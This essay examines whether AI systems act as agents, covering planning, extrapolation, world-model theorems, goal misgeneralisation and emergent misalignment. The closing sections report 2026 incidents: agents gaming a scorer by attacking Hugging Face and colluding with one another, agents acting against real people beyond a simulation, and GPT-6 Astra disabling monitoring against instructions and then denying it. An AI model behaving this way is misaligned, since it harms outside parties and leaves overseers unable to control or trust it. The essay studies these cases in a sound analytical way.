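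Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right, and suppressing its internal features for the planned word made it do worse. The larger models also rhymed couplets more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the models worked backwards from the rhyme. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of forward and backward planning for rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

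The disagreement may be partly about measurement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a researcher can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing that information changes the rhyme. A study that relied on the first kind would find more planning. Some language models do seem to plan a few words ahead without writing the plan down, though unevenly. Many current models also write out long plans before they answer. No one would call that intuition, though the same parameters produce both kinds of planning.

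### An evaluator that never acts and a planner that does

Intuition does not mark an agent, because a system can have excellent intuition without being an agent, and some agents have no intuition.

Leela's value network has excellent intuition about chess. Used alone, it takes a position and estimates the result of the game. It doesn't play moves, and a person who consults it is using a tool. A few lines of code that play the move leading to the best-rated position would turn it into a chess player without improving its judgement.

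A greenhouse controller with no learned patterns can still be an agent on the simple definition, because it selects and carries out actions towards a goal. Suppose the target for soil moisture is 30 and the current reading is 27. Every hour, the controller lists the eight ways to open or close a valve over the next three hours. To predict the moisture under each schedule, it subtracts 2 points an hour and adds 5 for each hour the valve is open. The schedule "open, closed, open" gives readings of 30, 28 and 31, which miss the target by a total of 3 points. No other schedule does better, so the controller opens the valve.

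The controller would struggle with a bigger job. Planning 24 hours ahead means choosing among 16.8 million schedules, and a second valve raises that to about 280 trillion. A learned sense of which schedules are worth considering would help, as AlphaGo's policy network helped its search. Intuition can therefore make an agent competent at tasks with too many options to search.

Intuition doesn't supply an agent's aims. A chess master's hunch about a move serves her wish to win, but she could have that wish without the hunch. To show that an agent made a decision in the strong sense, we would need evidence about the wish.

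Dreyfus could object that none of these machines has intuition in his sense. He thought that people pick out what is relevant because of their bodies and needs, and a chess network has neither. If intuition requires needs of one's own, it may well mark an agent, but because of those needs. Barandiaran and colleagues hold a similar view, since they require an agent to have something at stake.

### Explaining and checking intuitive decisions

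Intuition more clearly affects how well people can check a machine's decision. If a program recommends moving the knight to g6 and shows its line of play, a moderately good player can confirm the move in seconds, because the opponent has only one legal reply and checkmate follows.

If the value network puts White's chance of winning at 62 per cent, there is no line of moves to follow, so she can only check the network's record. She might collect 1,000 positions from separate games that it rated at 62 per cent, leaving out draws, and count how many White went on to win. If the ratings are accurate, White should usually have won between 59 and 65 per cent of them. A result in that range would be a good reason to trust the network on similar positions, but it wouldn't show that 62 per cent is right for this one, or that the network will do as well on positions unlike those she collected.

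People can sometimes learn a machine's intuition well enough to judge its decisions for themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters through example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions. This is encouraging, since it means humans could learn at least some of what the network had learned. But four people are a small sample, and a bank clerk who has to approve a network's loan decisions is unlikely to understand lending as well as a grandmaster understands chess.

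Asking the machine to explain itself is less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had added two numbers in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. Such an explanation can describe a correct way to add without describing how the model got its answer.

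Looking inside Leela's policy network can help, but Sandmann's puzzles suggest that the network can find a checkmate in two and still not play it. A user who sees the network miss the checkmate therefore can't conclude that it failed to find it, nor can an engineer who has located the look-ahead inside the network assume that it will play the move.

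## Whether extrapolation marks an agent

Researchers use the word "extrapolation" for at least three things: answering for an input outside the range of the training data, handling a new kind of task, and producing new knowledge. Whether extrapolation separates agents from tools better than intuition does depends on which meaning is used. A spam filter handles inputs outside the range of its training data every day, but very few machines have produced new knowledge.

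### Outside the range of the training data

If a spam filter looked only at the number of links, and its training messages had between zero and six, the range would be zero to six. If it looked at two features, say length and number of links, we could plot the training messages as dots on paper and stretch a rubber band around them. The area inside the band is the convex hull of the dots, which contains every point that a weighted average of the dots can produce. If only long messages had many links in training, a short message with six links would fall outside the band, even though its length and number of links are each ordinary.

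The definition works for any number of facts, or dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use it to argue that with more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the hull. They rely on a theorem about N training points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the probability that a new point from the same ball lies inside the hull behaves as follows when d grows:

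- it tends to 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d;
- it tends to 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d.

For 100 dimensions, the threshold is 2^50 / 100, or about 11 trillion training points. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million training images, each made of 150,528 numbers. The theorem describes a limit as the number of dimensions grows, so it is only a rough guide at 100 dimensions. It also assumes that points are scattered evenly through a ball, and photographs are not.

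The second half of the statement also seems to be wrong, but correcting it strengthens their case. Nearly all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so half of all points lie more than 99.3 per cent of the way from the centre to the surface. A new point that far out can be inside the hull only if some training point lies in the thin cap of the ball beyond it. That cap holds less than one part in 10^90 of the volume, so even a billion times 11 trillion examples would almost certainly leave it empty.

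New images usually fall outside the hull even when they are represented by the smaller set of internal features that a neural network computes from raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network that produces 512 features. When they used 10 of the features, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes its extent as limited, so new images are usually not very far outside the hull.

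Spam filters extrapolate too. An office might have 5,000 labelled emails and a filter that checks for 10,000 different words. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when there are more dimensions than examples, a new point will almost never lie in the convex hull of the training data. For instance, a message lies outside the hull if it contains a word that appeared in no training message.

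The small filter that used ten yes-or-no questions is an even clearer case. Each combination of answers is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners, so the 24 combinations that the staff never labelled all lie outside the hull of the 1,000 labelled ones. Even the program that classified every new combination as "not spam" was extrapolating on all 24.

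In this sense, whether a system extrapolates depends on the input and the training data, not on what the system does with them. Extrapolation therefore can't distinguish agents from tools, or even good filters from bad ones. An input's distance from the hull may still be a useful warning. The reading list had forty links, far outside a range that stopped at six, and the filter got it badly wrong.

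### New kinds of task

People who are impressed that a machine can extrapolate usually mean that it can do something unlike what it practised. The AI researcher François Chollet graded this ability in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Programs at the lowest level don't generalise because they never meet anything uncertain, such as a noughts-and-crosses program with every position worked out. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, as a spam filter does. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations that the makers could not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means coping with entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in abstract ways, as people sometimes do.

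Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. If the developers know what the test will be, they can build in the answer, and a good score then reflects their work. Unlimited practice can also make a system very good at one task while it generalises hardly at all, so he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience.

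ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

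| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's parameters were the same in every run, but it did much better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

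OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described similar changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its main point. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain.

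Which score is better depends on the question. To compare models, we want the same harness for all of them. To learn how a finished product handles unfamiliar situations, the score with the adapter is probably more accurate, because customers will use the model with its memory on. In both cases, the model and the surrounding software generalise together, just as the model and the loop together made an agent.

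In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not get its score by trying everything. It also kept notes on each game's rules in its own shorthand. ARC Prize takes this as real progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra matches people generally. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win.

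Anything that does well on ARC-AGI-3 is an agent on the simple definition, but only because the test requires the player to act. The first ARC puzzles did not require action. A system received a few pairs of coloured grids and had to produce the missing grid in a new pair, so it could solve a puzzle it had never seen, give the answer to a person, and remain a tool. The greenhouse controller, by contrast, was an agent but could not do a new kind of task.

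The designers of each game fixed the winning condition in advance, and the people who ran the test set the model to play. Nobody told the model what counted as winning, and working that out seems closer to having a goal of its own than following a stated goal does. But the goal still came from other people, just as a new employee who works out what her manager wants without being told shows good judgement about an aim that is still her manager's.

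### New knowledge

The most demanding sense of extrapolation is discovering something that nobody knew. Mathematics is a good place to look for this because proofs can be checked and experts usually know whether a problem was open, but mistakes still happen. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually done a useful literature search, finding solutions in papers that other people had already published.

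Company announcements also leave out the failures. The research group Epoch AI therefore built a test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, and reported the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important, all unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access and no human help.

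A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. From these results, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) calculate in *FrontierMath Erdős* an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. Further, less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, brought the total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

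The 3 per cent may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because Lean adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, about distances between points, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written proof could cite.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That figure includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so we can't compare it with the 3 per cent, but it does show that the first results were out of date within two months.

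One of Astra's extra solutions illustrates this kind of knowledge. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. It succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, so neither counted towards the official score.

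That answer can't have been in the training data, since nobody had it, but the ideas behind it may have been. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. Experts can need a long time to decide how much of a proof is new. The same is true of people's proofs, so this is a reason to be cautious about these five results, not to deny that a machine can produce new knowledge.

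The results are much weaker evidence about agency. Epoch ran Astra as an agent, with a command line and the ability to hand parts of the work to copies of itself. But its final output was a proof for mathematicians to read, much like the plan that Karnofsky's tool would report. Acting in a loop helped Astra find the proof, but a system can sometimes produce new knowledge without one. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, has predicted the shapes of a great many proteins that nobody had measured, without acting on its predictions.

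Astra also didn't choose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, and that many mathematicians find it harder to come up with the right question. A system that kept picking its own questions would be better evidence of a decision in the strong sense, though we would still have to ask where its taste in questions came from.

### Reasoning against the data

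Some people accept that AI predicts extremely well but deny that this amounts to deciding. Felin and Sako argue for this view in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*. They say an AI system is "necessarily always backward-looking" because its outputs depend on what it learned from past data. They argue that the most important decisions need what they call counter-to-data reasoning. People can disagree with the evidence they have, form a theory about why it is wrong, and run experiments to get better evidence.

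Their main example is Airbnb. In the 2000s, investors and hotel experts saw no evidence that travellers would pay to sleep in strangers' homes. The founders thought the obstacle was a lack of trust and that something like a rating system could remove it. They built the service and so created the missing evidence. A system trained on the data of the time would presumably have agreed with the experts.

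Felin and Sako support this with examples of language models failing at simple puzzles. One gives the model an alphabet with a few letters swapped and asks which letter comes next. Another asks how many sisters Alice's brother has, if Alice has four brothers and one sister. The answer is two, but many models said one. Felin and Sako also cite Chollet's puzzles, on which people were still well ahead of OpenAI's o3 model of December 2024. This evidence is much weaker now. Less than two years after o3, Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. It did so by trying things and seeing what happened, which is experimenting to get new data, if only in a very small world.

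The Erdős results count against the more general argument. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists, and the mathematical literature recorded their suspicion. Astra learned from such literature, yet proved that no such network can exist. So a system can learn only from past work and still correct a mistake in it. The argument that outputs are a function of inputs has the same weakness as the old argument that a computer only follows its program, since neither accounts for how much can follow from what a system already has.

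Still, mathematics is a favourable case. Astra had to prove or disprove each statement, so disagreeing with Erdős was one of its two options, and Lean could check the result without any new facts about the world. The founders of Airbnb could not have checked their idea this way. They had to spend years and other people's money to find out whether they were right, and they got one try. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the Erdős problems test that kind of decision, so the results don't refute a narrower version of Felin and Sako's claim.

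The Airbnb story is also weaker evidence than it seems, because we don't hear about the founders who defied the experts and failed. Suppose that 1,000 founders defy the experts and five succeed. An expert who predicts failure every time is right 995 times. But if each success returns 500 times the money invested, an investor who backs all 1,000 equally gets back £2.50 for every £1. She can accept the expert's prediction in every case and still invest. Backing an unlikely idea therefore sometimes requires only weighing how much a success would be worth, rather than reasoning against the data. A machine can do that too, provided that somebody has a decent estimate of the success rate.

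The founders did have a reason to care whether the idea worked. If that is the real difference between their decision and a machine's prediction, the difference concerns goals and has little to do with extrapolation.

### What a system must learn in order to cope with change

The best argument for connecting extrapolation with agency comes from two theorems. Both show that a system that does well in a wide range of new situations must have learned how its world works.

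Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider changes to the environment. They describe the environment as a set of variables, some of which cause others. A shift forces one of the variables to a new value, or changes it by some fixed rule, and shifts can also be mixed at random. They measure performance by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one. The theorem has four main assumptions:

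1. The system has low regret after every such shift, on any variable in the environment, without retraining.
2. It is told which shift has occurred.
3. Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine how well it does, apart from the decision itself.
4. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single policy is best everywhere.

For almost all environments, someone who knew only the system's decisions could therefore reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact if the decisions are always the best ones. If they are slightly worse, it is approximate and may leave out some weak causal links.

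A small example shows how much decisions can reveal. A robot that can't see the lawn has to say whether it is wet, and gets a point if it is right. With probability p the experimenter turns on the sprinkler, and otherwise she makes sure the lawn is dry. The robot knows p but not which of the two she did. If the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability a, the lawn is wet with probability p × a, and the robot should switch from "dry" to "wet" when this passes one half. Suppose it switches at p = 0.625. Then a must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8, so the robot's answers of "wet" and "dry" reveal that the sprinkler works 80 per cent of the time.

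In a second paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. The system now acts over many steps, and its policy takes a goal as an input. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the system can see which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of actions don't change over time. The system must also be competent. For any goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then anyone with access to the policy can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

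√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that a push opens a sticking door with probability 0.8, and that the robot achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate. We can estimate the 0.8 by offering the robot a choice of two goals. Both require it to push the door 100 times, but in one the door must open at most k times, and in the other more than k times. A competent robot changes its choice when k is near 80. If the robot can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is accurate to within 0.06, but if it can handle only two steps, the error could be as large as 0.6, which would tell us almost nothing.

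These assumptions are strict, and no real system has low regret on every possible shift or goal. But the conclusion seems to hold under somewhat weaker assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states, and could still recover a fairly accurate model of it from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves one version for average performance and another for systems that can't see the whole state of their environment. He adds that a system is forced to learn a distinction only if its goals test that distinction.

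The 2024 theorem also bears on Felin and Sako's claim that AI finds only correlations while people understand causes. Records of umbrellas and rain, for example, can show that the two go together, but not by themselves that rain causes people to carry umbrellas. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data don't settle what causes what, no system can learn from those data to cope with every shift. Felin and Sako are therefore right about a system that has only passive records and no helpful assumptions. A system that can run its own experiments, or that learns from text in which people describe theirs, is better placed to learn causes.

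### Why a model of the world does not make an agent

The theorems show that competence requires knowledge. It doesn't follow that anything with a good model of the world must be an agent.

A weather service might have an excellent model of the atmosphere that can predict what would happen if someone seeded the clouds, but the model can sit on a disk for years without seeding any. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles, such as the design Bengio proposes, as essentially world models. They also say that their theorem proves only that a policy contains a model, not that the system uses the model to plan.

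Richens and Everitt also prove, in the other direction, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any given goal. But someone has to supply the goal, do the calculation and carry out the result. A city map is enough to work out the way to the station or the airport, but it doesn't determine which to go to. A good model therefore makes it easier to build a capable agent, which is a reason to take Tallinn's short loop seriously.

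An agent can also work without a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if a system only has to achieve goals in its very next step, even perfect behaviour isn't enough to infer anything about the probabilities in its environment. The system can pick the best action each time without having learned how likely that action is to succeed, and it is still an agent on the simple definition.

The word "agent" in the titles of these papers is broad as well. The third assumption of the 2024 theorem excludes tasks in which the system's action changes the world and so affects how well it does. The remaining tasks include classifying images, predicting a patient's risk and sorting mail. A spam filter that kept working through every change in spammers' habits would count as a robust agent under the theorem, and would have learned much about what causes spam. But it would still be a tool in an office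 where it only labels messages for someone to read.

In the 2025 theorem, the policy receives each goal from outside, just as it receives its observations. So the robot at the sticking door could meet every condition for thousands of goals it had never practised, while the person testing it supplied every one.

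## Whether systems act on goals that nobody gave them

Some machine-learning systems have pursued goals that neither their makers nor their users gave them. The clearest cases come from small experiments, because the researchers know exactly what they rewarded.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. They used 100,000 computer-generated levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. In every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

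The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the character's reach. The network still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system, after a distribution shift, competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training.

The reward was correct, since the network got it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first over the second. This is another case of underspecification, but here the training levels leave open which goal the system will pursue.

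When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often, and more variation helped further. A character that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun of the original experiment, the network got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. At that rate, a network that always ran right would miss the coin in 41 per cent of the altered training levels, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all training levels. A small loss of reward was apparently enough to change what the network learned to pursue.

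The network's score of 59 per cent is weak evidence that it was after the coin even some of the time. The baseline in the rerun was 55.5 per cent, and the researchers thought the network could have gained the difference just by avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it run straight past coins.

Since the coin had always been next to a wall, the network might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The character reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the system as a whole may not have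 had a single goal.

### A wrong goal and plain incompetence

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any kind of learned system. It has three conditions, all of which concern the new situation:

1. The system still has the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal, in the sense that a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough.
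2. Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

One example is a simulated agent that gets a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is simply incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round every obstacle, and kept following even though it could observe that it was losing points.

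The score in this experiment was correct, unlike the output target in Wiener's bottle factory, which left out whether anyone wanted the bottles. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system may have both faults, learning from an imperfect score and then generalising badly.

Competence can make the outcome worse. An agent that stood still among the spheres would have scored about zero, while the skilled follower scored far lower. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving a system's predictions of the world, a normal remedy, can backfire. If the system plans using a mistaken estimate of which outcomes are good, more accurate predictions make it better at reaching the wrong ones.

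Shah and colleagues say that their definition doesn't require a system to have an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. The definition concerns behaviour, in the tradition of Dennett, so a system can meet all three conditions without deciding anything in the strong sense.

### Whether "goal" explains more than "correlation"

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun network learned a correlation between coins and the right-hand side of the screen, and that "goal" is too grand a word for that. This is a fair complaint about CoinRun, because "move right, and jump if something is in the way" is about as short as "try to reach the right-hand end" and predicts nearly the same behaviour. Similarly, a rule about walls was enough to explain the behaviour of the wall-following triangle in Orseau's maze.

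Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained a network to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. The path to the corner often leads away from it for a while, so a network following a rule like "go up and to the right" would get stuck at the first dead end. Knowing that the network is heading for the corner helps a great deal in predicting its route through a new maze. The correlation between cheese and corner explains how the network came to head there, so the two explanations are compatible, but the correlation alone doesn't predict the route.

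Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau's calculation to paths on a simple grid. It gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a path leading reliably to the wrong place came from an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They constructed these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the result is stronger support for the method than evidence about the trained networks.

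In the researchers' third game, the network got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It also occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. A learned attraction to anything that looks like a key explains this behavior better than a goal of having keys.

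Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asks for each value before answering. Gopher then performed well on sums with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before it answers. Copying the pattern in the examples would produce the same result, and they report no test of whether Gopher would work around an obstacle to ask a question.

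The word "goal" therefore explains more when a system reaches the same outcome by different routes, where a simple habit would fail. Even then, how well the word fits can be a matter of degree. In another of Shah's games, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. But it didn't always put shields first, so its behaviour fell somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the most mistaken one.

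Samuel would probably have called the maze network's goal of reaching the corner a derived intention, since it came from a training procedure that people wrote. But the subgoals of his checkers program served the goal he had set, while the network's goal leads it away from the cheese once somebody moves the cheese out of the corner. It is hard to see in what sense people gave the network that goal.

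### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models can change less predictably. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model, meaning that they trained it further on a narrow set of examples, in this case code with security holes. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both cases, so the model must have learned something about the apparent intention behind it.

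*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on wrong answers in many other fields, and after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so the cause can't just be that fine-tuning wears that training away. The researchers explain the effect by patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of character, which they call personas. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the unpleasant ones, above all a "toxic persona". A small amount of harmless fine-tuning, even on unrelated subjects, reversed the change.

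The 2026 paper on the persona subspace tested this account by changing the patterns directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples produced a misalignment rate of 27.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the shared persona pattern from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero. When they added the pattern to a model without fine-tuning, the rate rose as they added more, up to 45.4 per cent. Removing the pattern from the weight updates but not from the activity left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent. Together, these results are strong evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour.

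Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for where such patterns come from. In four models whose parameters are public, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening a single pattern. The rates in these papers come from different models and methods, so the gap between 62 and 45 means little. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misbehave, so exposure to dark material isn't a sufficient explanation. Fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did, perhaps because answering questions as a villain trains a model to speak as one, while a story about a villain teaches it what villains are like.

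"Character" predicts the results best. "Learned correlation" is too weak if it means a correlation between insecure code and bad behaviour, because the control used almost the same code. "Goal" is not much better, because harmful answers on unrelated subjects don't amount to an outcome that the model is trying to bring about, and an aim that a little harmless training can remove seems more like a role than a settled purpose. A character can have goals, though, and a model playing one might pursue them when it acts through software tools. The rates above don't show whether it would keep pursuing the same goal from one task to the next.

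### Three incidents from 2026

In these experiments, the researchers chose what to vary. In the incidents of 2026, investigators had to work backwards from what had already happened.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a designated program through a specified flaw and return a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and attack nothing else. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research.

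Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing mark anyway. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. The model found that 97 wanted the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents (an agent could have several reasons).

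The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests the same month, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. AISI concluded that the agents did this to complete the task it had set them, but it could not say how far they understood that the people were real.

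A column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes a smaller case. Someone told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra not to disable monitoring while it modified some software. It removed the monitoring anyway and then denied it, although it had acknowledged the removal in its recorded reasoning. The column doesn't report an investigation, but suggests that the model may have resolved conflicting instructions badly, for instance if someone told it to finish the job, keep a safety feature and follow an example that clashed with the other two.

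### An objective with poor limits, a faulty test or a choice

Many engineers think such cases can be explained without supposing that the machine has its own intentions. In an interview with The New Indian Express, the technology executive K Ramarao Kanneganti compares an agent to a cleaner told to clean a house and enter only by the front door. If the door is locked, a weak system stops. A more capable one looks for a spare key, and an even more capable one may look for another way in, but it is still trying to clean the house. On this reading, the fault lies with whoever assumed that the limits were obvious.

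This fits AISI's conclusion well but the Hugging Face attack less well, because many of the agents there recognised the limit. The investigators found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and none concluding that it was an intended part. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but held back from steps that could have shut down the company's machines. In most cases, though, the agents didn't give the limit enough weight to stop.

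Others blame the tests. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who says researchers essentially triggered the incident by assigning about 200 impossible tasks. AISI also found that it had misconfigured some of its prompts, which led agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there.

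Poor test design explains much of why these agents had a motive and an opportunity to overstep their limits, but not why some of AISI's agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Out-Law also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to promote the developers' products. That seems unlikely for AISI, a government body that was reporting a failure of its own precautions.

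The third reading is that the systems made a choice. In the weak sense of "decision" they clearly did, since agents in similar positions weighed similar options and a few declined. OpenAI wrote that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but this is true on all three readings, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

The best evidence that systems act on goals nobody gave them is how the agents at OpenAI treated one another. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but many shared their findings when doing so didn't help with their own task, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. A machine pursuing only its assigned objective would have little reason to do this. But several of those agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Training may also have rewarded cooperation in some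 earlier setting, in which case the agents were repeating a learned habit.

All of this depends on what the agents wrote while they worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added numbers, and an agent's stated reason for joining an attack could also be wrong. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much text to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying about what it read, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

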